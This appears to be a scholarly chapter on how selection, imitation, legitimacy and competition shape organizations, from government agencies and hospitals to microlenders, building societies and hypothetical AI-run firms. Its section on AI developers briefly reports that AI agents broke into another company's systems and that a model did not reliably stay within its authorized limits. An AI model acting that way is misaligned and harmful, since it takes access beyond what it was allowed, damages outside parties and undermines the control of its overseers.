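If defending its budget helps an agency survive, selection could fill a government with agencies that are good at defending their budgets, whether or not their officials care about money for its own sake. The political scientist Theodore Lowi wrote in 1979 that an agency's resources favour its survival. Lewis tested two related measures, and neither offers much support. Agencies with their own line in the federal budget had an estimated 13% lower risk of closing, but the margin of error runs from a risk about a third lower to one slightly higher. Among the 247 agencies with budget figures, the size of the initial budget made no detectable difference.

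Kaufman had suggested that agencies might also endanger one another by competing for money. Lewis found instead that agencies were less likely to be closed in years when the government was adding more of them, possibly because tax revenue was also growing.

The source of an agency's money may matter more than the amount. In the British study, agencies that relied less on budget appropriations had some protection from closure. An agency funded by licence fees, for instance, can lose favour with a minister without immediately losing its income.

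These studies measure how much money agencies had or where it came from, not how hard officials fought for it, so they provide no direct evidence on budget-protecting behaviour. A simple comparison of lobbying and survival could easily mislead, because officials are likely to lobby hardest when someone is trying to close their agency. Lobbying could then appear to reduce an agency's chances of survival even if it helps.

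## Selection and copying for legitimacy

An organization is legitimate when the people whose support it needs accept it as proper, whether or not it performs well. British ministers were no more likely to close agencies that missed their targets than agencies that met them. People who fund an organization but can't easily judge its work may look instead at whether it has the departments, rules and qualified staff they expect. Organizational ecologists infer legitimacy from the number of similar organizations, but an organization can also gain it by adopting an approved structure.

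### Structures that look proper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure (its offices, departments and written policies) from what its staff do each day. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had carried out. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation, which goes back to Weber, that elaborate formal structures spread because they coordinate complicated work and so give organizations an advantage over competitors.

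Meyer and Rowan start instead from shared beliefs about how a sensible organization is arranged. People expect a hospital to have a surgical department and a large employer to have a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people accept them without checking the results, though the beliefs may be true. An organization without the expected parts can be accused of negligence even if it does its job well. Forecasts by a firm's economists might reassure investors even if nobody reads them. If the firm's plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

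Meyer and Rowan proposed that accepted structures bring an organization more resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they make it more efficient. This should matter most where output is hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car and a court can find it defective, but a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. How hard output is to judge can also change over time. American schools once gave specific training, which people judged by strict standards of efficiency, but later offered vaguer services, which people judged by certificates.

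### Keeping the structure apart from the work

A structure chosen to win approval often gets in the way of the work. Two professions may claim authority over the same decision, or a compulsory curriculum may not suit a school's pupils. A school that rejected the curriculum would lose support, but one that followed it exactly might teach badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that the stable solution, which they called decoupling, is to keep the official structure while staff do the work however they can.

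A decoupled organization leaves the work to professionals and seldom inspects it. Its goals become categories of activity rather than results, as in "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Information about results is scarce, and outsiders rarely ask for it, because accrediting bodies and trustees tend to accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan observed that the American federal government usually evaluated only the social programmes it did not fully control.

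Decoupling isn't necessarily fraud. Staff who trust one another may coordinate informally and get better results than the official rules would allow. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling leaves society worse off.

Decoupling limits how much selection can shape practice. Suppose two schools have the same timetable and equally qualified teachers, but only one teaches reading well. If inspectors and parents look only at the timetable and the qualifications, both schools are equally likely to survive. Selection can then spread the timetable but has no effect on the teaching. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but differ in practice.

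### Three routes to similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations in the same field become alike, a process they called isomorphism. They distinguished similarity caused by competition from similarity caused by institutions, and described three ways the institutional kind arises.

Coercion makes organizations more alike through political influence and the need for legitimacy. In the 1880s, New York and Massachusetts passed laws requiring their cities to adopt civil service systems, so those cities acquired similar hiring rules.

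In the mimetic route, managers who don't know what will work copy organizations that seem more legitimate or successful. A new charity that can't measure its effect might model its annual report on a famous charity's. Alchian also described owners copying firms that seemed successful, but he meant success in making profits, whereas a charity may have only reputations to judge by.

The normative route works through professions. In Meyer and Rowan's example, psychologists developed a theory of staff selection, training programmes certified people in it, and personnel departments then appeared in many kinds of organization. Managers who learned the same methods may introduce them wherever they work, even without a law or famous model to follow.

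All three routes usually work by adaptation, but each can also involve selection, and different records would show it.

| Route | Usual process | When it involves selection | Records that would show which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Compulsion | A regulator closes organizations that refuse, or denies them a licence | Dates of the rule and of compliance, and what happened to those that refused |
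| Mimetic | Imitation | Founders copy organizations that have survived | Contacts between organizations, and whose version the copy resembles |
| Normative | Recruitment and training | Organizations without certified staff lose clients and close | Managers' training and hiring dates, compared with the date of the change |

Suppose 40 of 100 clinics have a safety committee when a law makes committees compulsory. Two years later, 10 clinics have closed, all of them without a committee, and 81 of the remaining 90 have one. The share with a committee has risen by 50 percentage points, from 40% to 90%. The closures alone would have raised it to 44.4%. Selection accounts for at most 4.4 points, and the other 45.6 come from clinics that set up committees. Even the 4.4 points might be unrelated to the law, since the clinics that closed could have done so because they were the poorest.

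DiMaggio and Powell also contended that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force making organizations bureaucratic. On this view, unlike Weber's manufacturers, a modern organization can come to resemble others without any threat from a competitor. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure competition and pressure from the state and the professions in the same organizations. Palmer and colleagues' findings on the multidivisional form give the claim some support for the 1960s. But they concern only one structure among very large corporations, and competition may matter more to small firms, which fail more often.

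### Civil service reform in American cities

Around 1900, most American cities relied on patronage. Elected officials gave jobs to their supporters, who then helped them win the next election. Civil service rules replaced patronage with competitive examinations and barred officials from dismissing staff for political reasons.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied when 167 cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Early adopters tended to be large cities with a bigger middle class. They concluded that cities that adopted the rules before about 1915 were trying to solve particular problems of government, while later adopters were following what had become the normal way to run a city. Many researchers have since looked for the same two stages elsewhere.

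The evidence for the later stage is indirect. If a city's characteristics no longer predict whether it adopts a reform, the city may be following a norm, but it may also be responding to something the researchers didn't measure. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (Ruhil, 2003) analysed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that state and city characteristics largely determined when and where reform happened. These characteristics included the length of officials' terms, the share of foreign-born residents and whether the state had its own merit system.

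Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, found another possible cause, which earlier research had mostly ignored. City employees wanted secure jobs, and some had organized to get them. Among 1,211 cities, those with a local branch of the firefighters' union were about 25 percentage points more likely to have civil service by 1940, after adjusting for population, region and other characteristics. The gap was 14 points between cities in the same state, and about 20 points when Anzia and Trounstine followed cities year by year from 1900.

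They don't claim that these figures measure the union's effect. The job security that civil service provided may also have made it easier for firefighters to organize, and some unmeasured feature of a city could have encouraged both unions and civil service. But having a union branch also predicted civil service one, two and five years later. Many early branches were near mines and steelworks, whose unions had little reason to care how cities hired their staff. There are also direct accounts of lobbying. Firefighters in Salem, Oregon, for example, distributed leaflets across the city in 1932.

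Public approval probably helped too. In a 1936 Gallup poll, about 88% of Americans preferred civil service to patronage. Yet 456 of the 1,674 cities in Anzia and Trounstine's records still hadn't adopted it by the last year with data, usually 1962. If cities had only been copying what looked proper, civil service would likely have spread faster. Approval may do little when officials would lose power by adopting a reform, unless a group such as the firefighters can harm them politically for delaying.

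Cities almost never close, so none of this is selection among cities. Any selection was among politicians, some of whom may have lost office for defending patronage. The federal government began to require merit systems only later, through a 1939 law covering state and local staff who administered certain federal funds.

### Quality programmes in hospitals

Adoption dates reveal little about how an organization uses a new practice, so Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, examined the form that total quality management took in American hospitals. Under this set of methods, staff measure errors and keep revising procedures to reduce them. The study combined survey answers with other records on more than 2,700 hospitals. Early adopters fitted the programme to their own hospitals and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version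 and gained legitimacy rather than efficiency.

The results fit conformity better than learning from earlier adopters. If late adopters had chosen the standard version because earlier hospitals had found that it worked, they should also have become more efficient. The results don't show how many hospitals would have closed or lost patients without a programme.

### Approval and survival in Toronto

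*Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) examined closures among 389 small voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, the same population that ecologists studied for the effects of core change. Organizations closed less often once they had a charity registration number or a listing in the community directory. This suggests that young organizations fail partly because outsiders have not yet accepted them, and not only because their staff are still learning to work together.

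*Institutional Linkages and Organizational Mortality* (Baum and Oliver, 1991) followed day care centres from 1971 to 1987. Centres were less likely to close if they had ties to government agencies or community organizations, such as a contract to provide subsidized places or a site shared with a church. This advantage grew as competition increased.

These studies come closer than the others to showing selection for legitimacy, because they compare how long organizations with and without outside approval survived. But approval itself may not be what kept them open. Registration lets a Canadian charity give its donors tax receipts, and a government contract brings income, so either could help an organization that nobody respected. Well-run organizations may also be better at filling in forms and winning contracts. A stronger test would compare charities whose applications were processed quickly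 with similar ones whose applications were delayed by a backlog. Comparing the effects of directory listings and registration would also help, because a listing brings recognition without a tax advantage.

### Do organizations really become more alike?

Organizations can adopt the same quality programme while becoming less alike in their prices, clients and methods. A rising number of adopters therefore doesn't by itself show growing similarity, though studies of isomorphism often treat it as evidence of that. Decoupling makes these counts even less reliable, because organizations may formally adopt a practice without using it in their work. Boxenbaum and Jonsson reviewed four decades of research in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* and concluded that the causal relationships among the three processes still needed examination.

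To measure similarity directly, researchers would have to record many traits of each organization at two dates and calculate how much the average pair differs at each date, treating formal structure and daily practice separately. They would also have to include organizations that closed, because the average difference falls when unusual organizations fail, even if no survivor has copied another.

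In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), Jens Beckert argued that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell described can also make organizations diverge. A government can force hospitals to specialize as easily as it can force them to offer the same services. Managers can imitate different models, and rival professional schools can teach incompatible methods. The mechanisms alone don't predict convergence, so explaining it also requires identifying the conditions under which it occurs.

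One reply is that organizations may converge within a field while fields move apart. DiMaggio's earlier research on New England, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, gives an example. In the mid-19th century, the same local venues offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare. Over time their programmes became standardized and elite culture separated from popular culture. Someone who studied only the elite venues would see convergence and miss the split visible across all venues. The reply is fair only if researchers define the field before they know the result. Otherwise they can always draw the boundary around organizations that look alike.

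Another objection is that a respectable structure may also work well. Aneja and Xu (2023) used post office records from more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905 to study the Pendleton Act of 1883, which protected some federal staff from political interference. As the reform reached more cities, delivery errors fell and productivity rose, most clearly in election years, when the reform reduced staff turnover. *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth* found that cities which adopted civil service spent a larger share of their budgets on roads and sewers. A city that adopted these rules merely to look modern could still have ended up with better services.

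Meyer and Rowan claimed that an accepted structure helps an organization survive independently of its efficiency. The structure could still be useful as well. The disagreement is over how much of the survival advantage comes from the structure's acceptance and how much from its usefulness. If organizations that keep a structure on paper but have stopped using it survive as well as those that still use it, that would be evidence that appearances account for most of the advantage.

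### Survival under inspection

The effect of selection by an evaluator depends on how closely what the evaluator checks is related to the work. Suppose inspectors judge 100 schools by their paperwork. The 50 with good paperwork each have a 2% chance of closing each year, and the other 50 each have a 20% chance. Half of all the schools teach well. No school changes its methods and no new ones open.

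| Share of schools that teach well, at the start | Well-taught share after five years |
|---|---|
| 60% of those with good paperwork, 40% of the rest | 55% |
| 50% of both groups | 50% |
| 40% of those with good paperwork, 60% of the rest | 45% |

In all three cases, good paperwork spreads from 50% of schools to 73%. Teaching improves only if schools with good paperwork were already more likely to teach well. It gets worse if paperwork takes up time teachers would otherwise spend on pupils, even though inspectors, teachers and parents all want better teaching.

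The relationship can also weaken once schools know what the inspectors look for, because paperwork is usually easier to copy than good teaching. If every school copied the best-looking files, each would have a 2% chance of closing, and the inspections would no longer favour good teaching.

Evaluators could test the pupils or visit without warning, but schools can prepare pupils for a test too. Meyer and Rowan emphasized that closer inspection also signals distrust and can damage the good faith on which informal coordination depends. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how much the paperwork now differs from the teaching, and inspectors can't learn that from the paperwork.

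## Mission drift under competition

Mission drift occurs when an organization's conduct moves away from the social purpose it was founded to serve. This can happen even while its official documents stay the same. Many hospitals, lenders to the poor and mutual societies began with aims other than profit and now compete with for-profit firms, so they are a good test of whether competition overrides an organization's aims.

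Drift can come about in four ways:

1. Organizations that have drifted survive, grow or attract imitators at higher rates than faithful ones.
2. Managers change course because they think the organization would otherwise fail.
3. Owners or members cash out, taking for themselves wealth that the organization built up for another purpose.
4. New staff arrive with different aims.

Only the first of these four is selection between organizations. The other three change existing organizations, so they belong in the second term of the Price equation. The difference matters in practice because a ban on selling a charity's assets would stop its owners from cashing out but wouldn't stop its managers from turning poor clients away.

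### Hospitals

In the United States, nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals compete for many of the same patients. Around 1990, Californian hospitals recovered only about 80% of the cost of treating patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In late 1990, the state began making extra payments to hospitals where Medicaid and uninsured patients accounted for at least 25% of costs. Qualifying hospitals received between $240 and $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient stayed there the following year. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by admitting a few more poor patients.

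Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used this change to compare how 397 hospitals responded to financial incentives. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both admitted more Medicaid patients, with no detectable difference in their responses. Public hospitals treated over 42% of the state's Medicaid patients before the change and 29% five years later. Their share of uninsured patients, for whom hospitals received no daily payment, rose from 38% to 48%.

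Private hospitals mostly saved the extra money. For every $100 they received, net worth rose by $85 at nonprofits and $100 at for-profits, a difference within the margin of error. Neither kind detectably increased its spending on care, buildings or equipment. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than those running for-profit ones.

The admissions are weak evidence for this conclusion, since a charitable hospital would also take more Medicaid patients once the state paid for them. The savings are harder to reconcile with charity, but a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, so it might reasonably keep a larger reserve. The results also don't show drift, because nonprofits may have behaved this way for decades.

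Competition can also change what a hospital does without changing what anyone there wants. Suppose a nonprofit hospital makes $5 million a year on heart surgery and uses it all to cover the losses of a psychiatric emergency unit ($3 million) and an HIV clinic ($2 million). A for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes 40% of the heart patients, which cuts the surgical profit to $3 million. The nonprofit must close the clinic or find another profitable service.

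Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, tested this idea on 45 services at American urban hospitals from 1988 to 2005. They reasoned that nonprofits trying to meet a whole community's needs would offer more unprofitable services where for-profits neglected them. Nonprofits secretly pursuing profit would behave the same whichever hospitals were nearby. Only nonprofits trying to provide as much of their own care as they could afford would shift towards profitable services when for-profits took their best-paying patients.

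The results fit the last of these best. The table compares nonprofits in markets where for-profits had more than 15% of the business with nonprofits in markets where for-profits had less than 10%.

| Service | Usual profitability | Difference in the chance that a nonprofit offers it where for-profits are common |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 percentage points |
| MRI scans | High | +5.8 points |
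| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 points |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 points |

For-profit competition had no detectable effect on nonprofit hospitals' profit margins, as one would expect if the hospitals were adjusting their services to break even. *Hospital ownership and medical services* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2009), the published version of the study, also found that nonprofits' services varied with the mix of hospitals around them.

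For-profits might choose cities where profitable services are already in demand. Horwitz and Nichols adjusted for income, age and many other local characteristics, but a check that relied on changes within each city gave only weak support. The timing of changes in home health care and skilled nursing is more persuasive. From 1993 to 1997, when these services paid well, nonprofits with many for-profit competitors were more likely than other nonprofits to offer them. When the services became less profitable, the same group cut back more sharply, a reversal that a fixed difference between cities would not explain.

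The hospitals' aims still matter. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz 2005) found that the three kinds of hospital specialized in services of different profitability, and that their differing objectives best explained this. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols 2011) found that rural nonprofits were more likely than rural for-profits to offer unprofitable services and responded less when a service's profitability changed. At least outside cities, this goes against Duggan's finding that the two kinds respond alike.

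There is little sign that for-profit hospitals have been replacing nonprofits. Nonprofits made up slightly under two thirds of general hospitals in American metropolitan areas, and ownership shares stayed fairly stable from 1988 to 2005. In Duggan's sample, ten nonprofits became for-profit between 1987 and 1995, and nine for-profits became nonprofit. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Majority of California Hospitals Now Owned by Large Multihospital Corporations* counted 15 changes to for-profit and 14 to nonprofit over twelve years. Most of the drift in hospitals therefore seems to come from managers adjusting services to cover costs. The studies provide little evidence about the effect of new staff because they did not track who joined or left.

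### Microfinance

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, usually without collateral. Many began as charities supported by donors, who pressed them in the 1980s and 1990s to cover their own costs. Muhammad Yunus, founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, warned that better-off clients would crowd out poorer ones in any lending scheme.

The cost of handling a loan gives lenders a reason to prefer richer clients. If the paperwork and visits cost $50 whatever the amount, a lender must charge 25% to recover that cost on a $200 loan but only 5% on a $1,000 loan. A lender that needs more profit can therefore raise its interest rates or make larger loans to people who can repay them.

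*Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) compared 346 lenders that together served nearly 18 million borrowers. The figures are medians for 2002–04, with average loan size given as a share of the yearly income of a household poorer than 80% of the country.

| | Nonprofit organizations (NGOs) | Profitable NGOs | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan | 48% | 60% | 224% |
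| Women among borrowers | 85% | 86% | 52% |
| Operating cost per $100 lent | $26 | $21 | $12 |
| Interest earned after inflation | 25% | 26% | 13% |

Banks lent to better-off people than NGOs did, if loan size is a fair guide to poverty. More than half of the NGOs still covered their costs, and they served much the same kinds of people as the NGOs that didn't. A lender could evidently stay open without giving up poor clients. But the typical NGO received a subsidy of $233 per borrower, adjusted for local prices, while the typical bank received none.

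Banks may always have had richer clients than NGOs, so the gap between them doesn't show that anyone drifted. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, looked for change over time among 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data that rating agencies had collected for 1998–2008. The average loan did not grow, even though average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas became more common. However, fewer lenders reported a deliberate preference for women, which was a change in the direction of drift.

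Mersland and Strøm also found that average loans were larger when lenders had higher profits or higher costs per client, and that costs mattered more. They concluded that efficient lenders can seek profit and still reach poor people, because lower costs offset the temptation to make fewer, larger loans. This is plausible, but a larger loan also brings in more profit and usually takes more work, so loan size could be driving profit and cost instead. Mersland and Strøm tried to rule this out by using earlier values of profit and cost, which helps only if those values aren't related to loan size in some other way.

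Their averages also count each lender once, whatever its size, so they could miss drift caused by selection. Suppose every NGO's average loan is 48% of a poor household's income and every bank's is 224%, as in the table. If banks' share of borrowers rises from 20% to 40%, the average loan per borrower rises from 83% to 118%, though no lender has changed its practices. New lenders can have the same effect. According to research described in American Banker's *Microlending*, for-profit start-ups had outnumbered nonprofit ones since 2005. The for-profits' average loan was nearly twice the nonprofits', and 59% of their borrowers were women, compared with 67% at nonprofits.

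Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit, is the best-known case of cashing out. In April 2007, its existing shareholders sold 30% of their holdings to the public, and the bank was soon valued at $1.6 billion. Its borrowers, mostly poor women, were paying about 94% a year on their loans, including tax. Muhammad Yunus said he was shocked. Supporters replied that profits had paid for growth from 60,000 customers in 2000 to over 800,000 in 2007, and that these customers would have had worse options without the bank.

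That growth was about 45% a year. The lenders in Mersland and Strøm's sample added clients at an average of 44% a year, so Compartamos grew at about the normal rate for its industry. The comparison is rough, because small lenders can grow quickly more easily, but it casts some doubt on the claim that such high interest rates were necessary. One analyst of the share sale thought the bank could have charged much less and still expanded, though somewhat more slowly.

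### British building societies

A building society is a mutual lender, owned by the people who save and borrow there. Until 1986, the law barred British building societies from becoming companies owned by outside shareholders. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the fifteen largest converted or joined a bank, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them.

According to *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, by Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, only large, profitable building societies converted from member ownership. Managers proposed nearly all of the conversions, saying they wanted more capital, lighter regulation and more freedom to compete with banks. Members approved the conversions and received a windfall for giving up their ownership.

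In *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, Stephens (2001) rejects the view that mutual ownership had become redundant. Stephens argues that changes in the mortgage industry left lenders with several workable strategies and made conversion necessary only in a few cases, where a larger company took over a small society. If this is right, managers had exaggerated the need to change.

Conversion didn't help the new banks to last. None of the ten survives as an independent bank, as the BSA, the societies' trade association, records:

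- Four (Cheltenham & Gloucester, National & Provincial, Bristol & West and Birmingham Midshires) joined larger banks when they gave up mutual status.
- Barclays bought Woolwich in 2000, Halifax merged with the Bank of Scotland in 2001, and the Spanish bank Santander bought Abbey National in 2004.
- In the financial crisis of 2008, the government nationalized Northern Rock and the mortgages of Bradford & Bingley, and Santander bought Alliance & Leicester.

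Shiwakoti and colleagues found that the mutuals that became banks had changed how they raised and lent money, which exposed them to more risk, and that their capital had weakened. Conversion also made them easier to take over, because shareholders can sell a company to a bidder, whereas a mutual's members must first agree to give up its mutual status. A bank could therefore be taken over while it was doing well, so its loss of independence did not necessarily mean it had failed.

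The societies that stayed mutual lost ground to the banks but still held about 18% of British retail deposits and 22% of outstanding home loans in 2017. Some also lost their independence. Britannia joined the Co-operative group in 2009, and its branches later became part of the Co-operative Bank. In 2025, according to BSA's *Mergers and conversions*, Coventry Building Society acquired that bank, returning it to mutual ownership. It is therefore not clear that selection favoured shareholder ownership over these decades.

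### AI developers

Two leading AI developers have recently loosened commitments they made for the public's benefit. One is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had once expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Critics, including former employees, objected that profits above the cap had been promised to the public.

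Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. But a pledge with this exception lapses when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

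Both cases look like managers changing course under competitive pressure, and OpenAI's change also let investors take more of the gains. Neither shows selection, because there are too few leading developers to compare how often strict and lenient ones survive.

Later events point the other way. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused more training in September. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

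These delays were a disadvantage in a close race, so competition does not always override caution. But a company that cared only about profit might also have paused after such incidents, for fear of lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. A long pause before any incident, while a rival pulled ahead, would be better evidence that a company was keeping to its aims.

### What protects a mission

An asset lock is a rule that keeps an organization's accumulated wealth from going to its owners or members. From 1997, the remaining building societies required new members to sign over to charity any windfall from a conversion, and no society has converted since 2000. Shiwakoti and colleagues partly credit this rule, but add that most of the remaining societies were too small to convert on their own.

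The timing suggests that the rule was not the only cause. If 6% of members left each year and new ones replaced them, 83% would still have been entitled to a windfall after three years, and about half after eleven. The rule would have become a strong barrier only gradually, although it immediately stopped people from opening accounts just to vote for a payout. Comparing societies of similar size that introduced the rule at different times would give better evidence.

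Nonprofit status is itself an asset lock, since a nonprofit can't distribute its profits. It didn't stop nonprofit hospitals in California from pursuing the highest-paying patients or saving the proceeds. Managers can still change what an organization does, even when an asset lock prevents anyone from cashing out.

A golden share has a similar limit. It gives its holder, often a foundation or a government, a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale or a change of purpose. It could have blocked the conversion of a building society. But a hospital that closes its psychiatric emergency unit, or a lender that gradually makes larger loans, may never put a decision before the holder. The holder also has to be willing to use the veto when the organization is short of money.

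Rules that bind every competitor relieve the pressure on managers more directly, because obeying them does not put an organization behind its rivals. Building societies show what can happen when rules bind only some competitors. By law, a society must keep at least 75% of its assets in loans secured on homes and raise at least half of its funds from members. Banks have no such limits. Managers gave escaping these limits as one reason for converting their societies into banks.

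Payments can work the same way as rules if every competitor is eligible. California's extra payments led private hospitals to admit more Medicaid patients, whatever their managers' motives. The state wanted better health but paid for days of care, and the hospitals responded to the payments. Infant mortality did not improve any faster in areas where more of these patients had moved from public to private hospitals.

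## Copying fidelity and speed of selection in AI-run organizations

Selection among organizations run by people is often weak, partly because founders can copy only some of what made an earlier organization succeed. An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. More of its methods exist as software, which its owners can copy exactly.

### Why good firms don't clone themselves

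Some firms stay far more efficient than their competitors for years. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why such firms don't clone themselves until every company descends from one exceptional ancestor. Branwen answers that corporations vary and undergo selection but don't replicate. A bacterium's offspring is hard to tell from the original, but a company's new subsidiary has different people and may lack whatever made the parent good.

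Firms do replicate to some extent, as franchises and spin-offs show, but they copy themselves badly. For example, few good practices spread between the Indian weaving mills.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the Price equation to reach a similar conclusion. By his figures, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and it can last that long because DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million bases. A company's character depends heavily on a few senior people, who can't be copied. He concluded that people design the complicated features of companies, and that bankruptcy adds only a little filtering afterwards.

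### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AI could remove this obstacle. He imagined a firm in which AI systems do every job. The firm could run a thousand copies of one outstanding engineer, all with the same skills and judgement. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together, or replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of the company's chief executive. A central copy could learn from what all the others had seen. Because the firm could copy its staff, teams and managers, it could also found another firm much like itself, which would allow firms to evolve.

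Patel was only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work, and he assumed AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Replication may not require such capable AI. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* suggests that businesses with human and AI staff could replicate by copying the agents and training new people for the remaining jobs. This argument is theoretical and preliminary, and the new people would presumably make the copy less exact.

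Cheap copying might also reduce the number of firms. Patel asks why a firm that can copy its own staff would pay another firm's markup. If such firms expanded instead of founding new ones, selection would have fewer firms to act on, though it could continue among departments within a firm.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a population will change in one round of selection:

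R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that their offspring inherit. The response, R, is the resulting change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose customer help desk firms answer 50% of questions correctly on average, and the firms that founders copy answer 60%, a selection differential of 10 points. If heritability is 0.2, as it might be when new staff have to learn the work, the new firms gain 2 points and average 52%. If heritability is 0.95, they gain 9.5 points and average 59.5%.

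The equation describes a population in which newcomers replace every firm each round. If some firms survive, they keep their own methods regardless of heritability, so closures can raise the average even if newcomers inherit nothing.

How long selection takes also depends on the length of each round. If the differential stays at 10 points, a gain of at least 18 points takes nine rounds at the lower heritability and two at the higher.

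| Length of a round | Time needed at heritability 0.2 | Time needed at heritability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 2 years |
| 4 weeks | 36 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1 week | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

In this table, better copying speeds up selection almost fivefold, and shortening each round from five years to a week speeds it up 260 times.

Accurate copying can matter much more than the table suggests, because the table assumes that each round builds on all the earlier gains. Newcomers might instead fill in whatever they don't inherit with ordinary practice from elsewhere, where the average is still 50%. At a heritability of 0.2, the average would then rise to 52%, 52.4% and 52.48% over three rounds, and never pass 52.5%. At 0.95, it would reach about 77% in the same time. Yudkowsky similarly argues that companies' distant descendants don't resemble them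 enough for the effects of selection to accumulate.

Heritability can also be low when copying is perfect. If half of the typical advantage in profit comes from luck or location, an exact copy of a profitable firm's software will inherit only about half of the firm's advantage.

Very short rounds have a different problem. A new loan brings in interest immediately, but the borrower may not default for a year or more. If investors copied the most profitable lenders every month, selection would be faster, but it would probably favour lenient lenders whose bad loans had not yet defaulted over strict ones.

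### What an organization can copy

| Part of the organization | How a new organization could get it |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that determine how an AI model responds) | Copy them exactly if it has access to them, or rent the same model |
| Prompts and tools | Copy them in minutes, though some tools need a new account |
| Records | Copy them exactly, unless a contract or privacy law forbids it |
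| Customers | Win its own or take some of the parent's |
| Reputation | Perhaps share the parent's name, but build its own record |
| Licences | Usually apply again |
| Capital | Raise it or take it from the parent |
| Physical plant | Buy, rent or build it |

A round of copying and selection can go no faster than its slowest necessary part. An online translation service might be able to copy itself in an afternoon. A company that stores frozen food could copy its software just as quickly but might wait 18 months for a second warehouse. Both copies would avoid one cause of the high failure rate among new organizations, because their staff would already know their jobs, but they would still need to earn customers' trust.

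A firm's methods may be easy for its offspring to copy but hard for its rivals. In Patel's example, General Motors could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's but couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or driving data without stealing them. He expects such intellectual property to become more valuable as skilled labour becomes cheap. Successful methods would then spread mostly as the firms that had them grew and produced offspring, and less through imitation.

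### Running out of variation

When organizations copy themselves exactly, selection uses up the differences it depends on. Suppose eight help-desk firms answer 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% of questions correctly, an average of 45%. Each round, the worst four close and each of the best four founds an exact copy. The average rises to 65%, then 75%, then 80%. It stops there because every firm is now a copy of the best original firm, and exact copying can't produce a better one.

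Copying errors would create new variation, and occasionally an error might produce a firm that answers 85% of questions correctly. AI systems could also deliberately write new versions of their prompts and tools and test thousands of them. Selection would then still have variation to act on, but more of the improvement would come from how the new versions were designed and less from selection.

Sharing base models also limits selection. A base model is the general-purpose AI model on which an organization builds its own system. Suppose 1,000 lenders each rent one of three base models, and the model alone determines how they judge self-employed applicants. Selection can then act on only three policies. If all three models overestimate these applicants' incomes by the same amount, closures can't correct the mistake, because no lender does better than the rest.

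When a developer updates its model, every lender that uses the model also changes, possibly overnight. In the Price equation, this change belongs in the second term even though no lender chose it.

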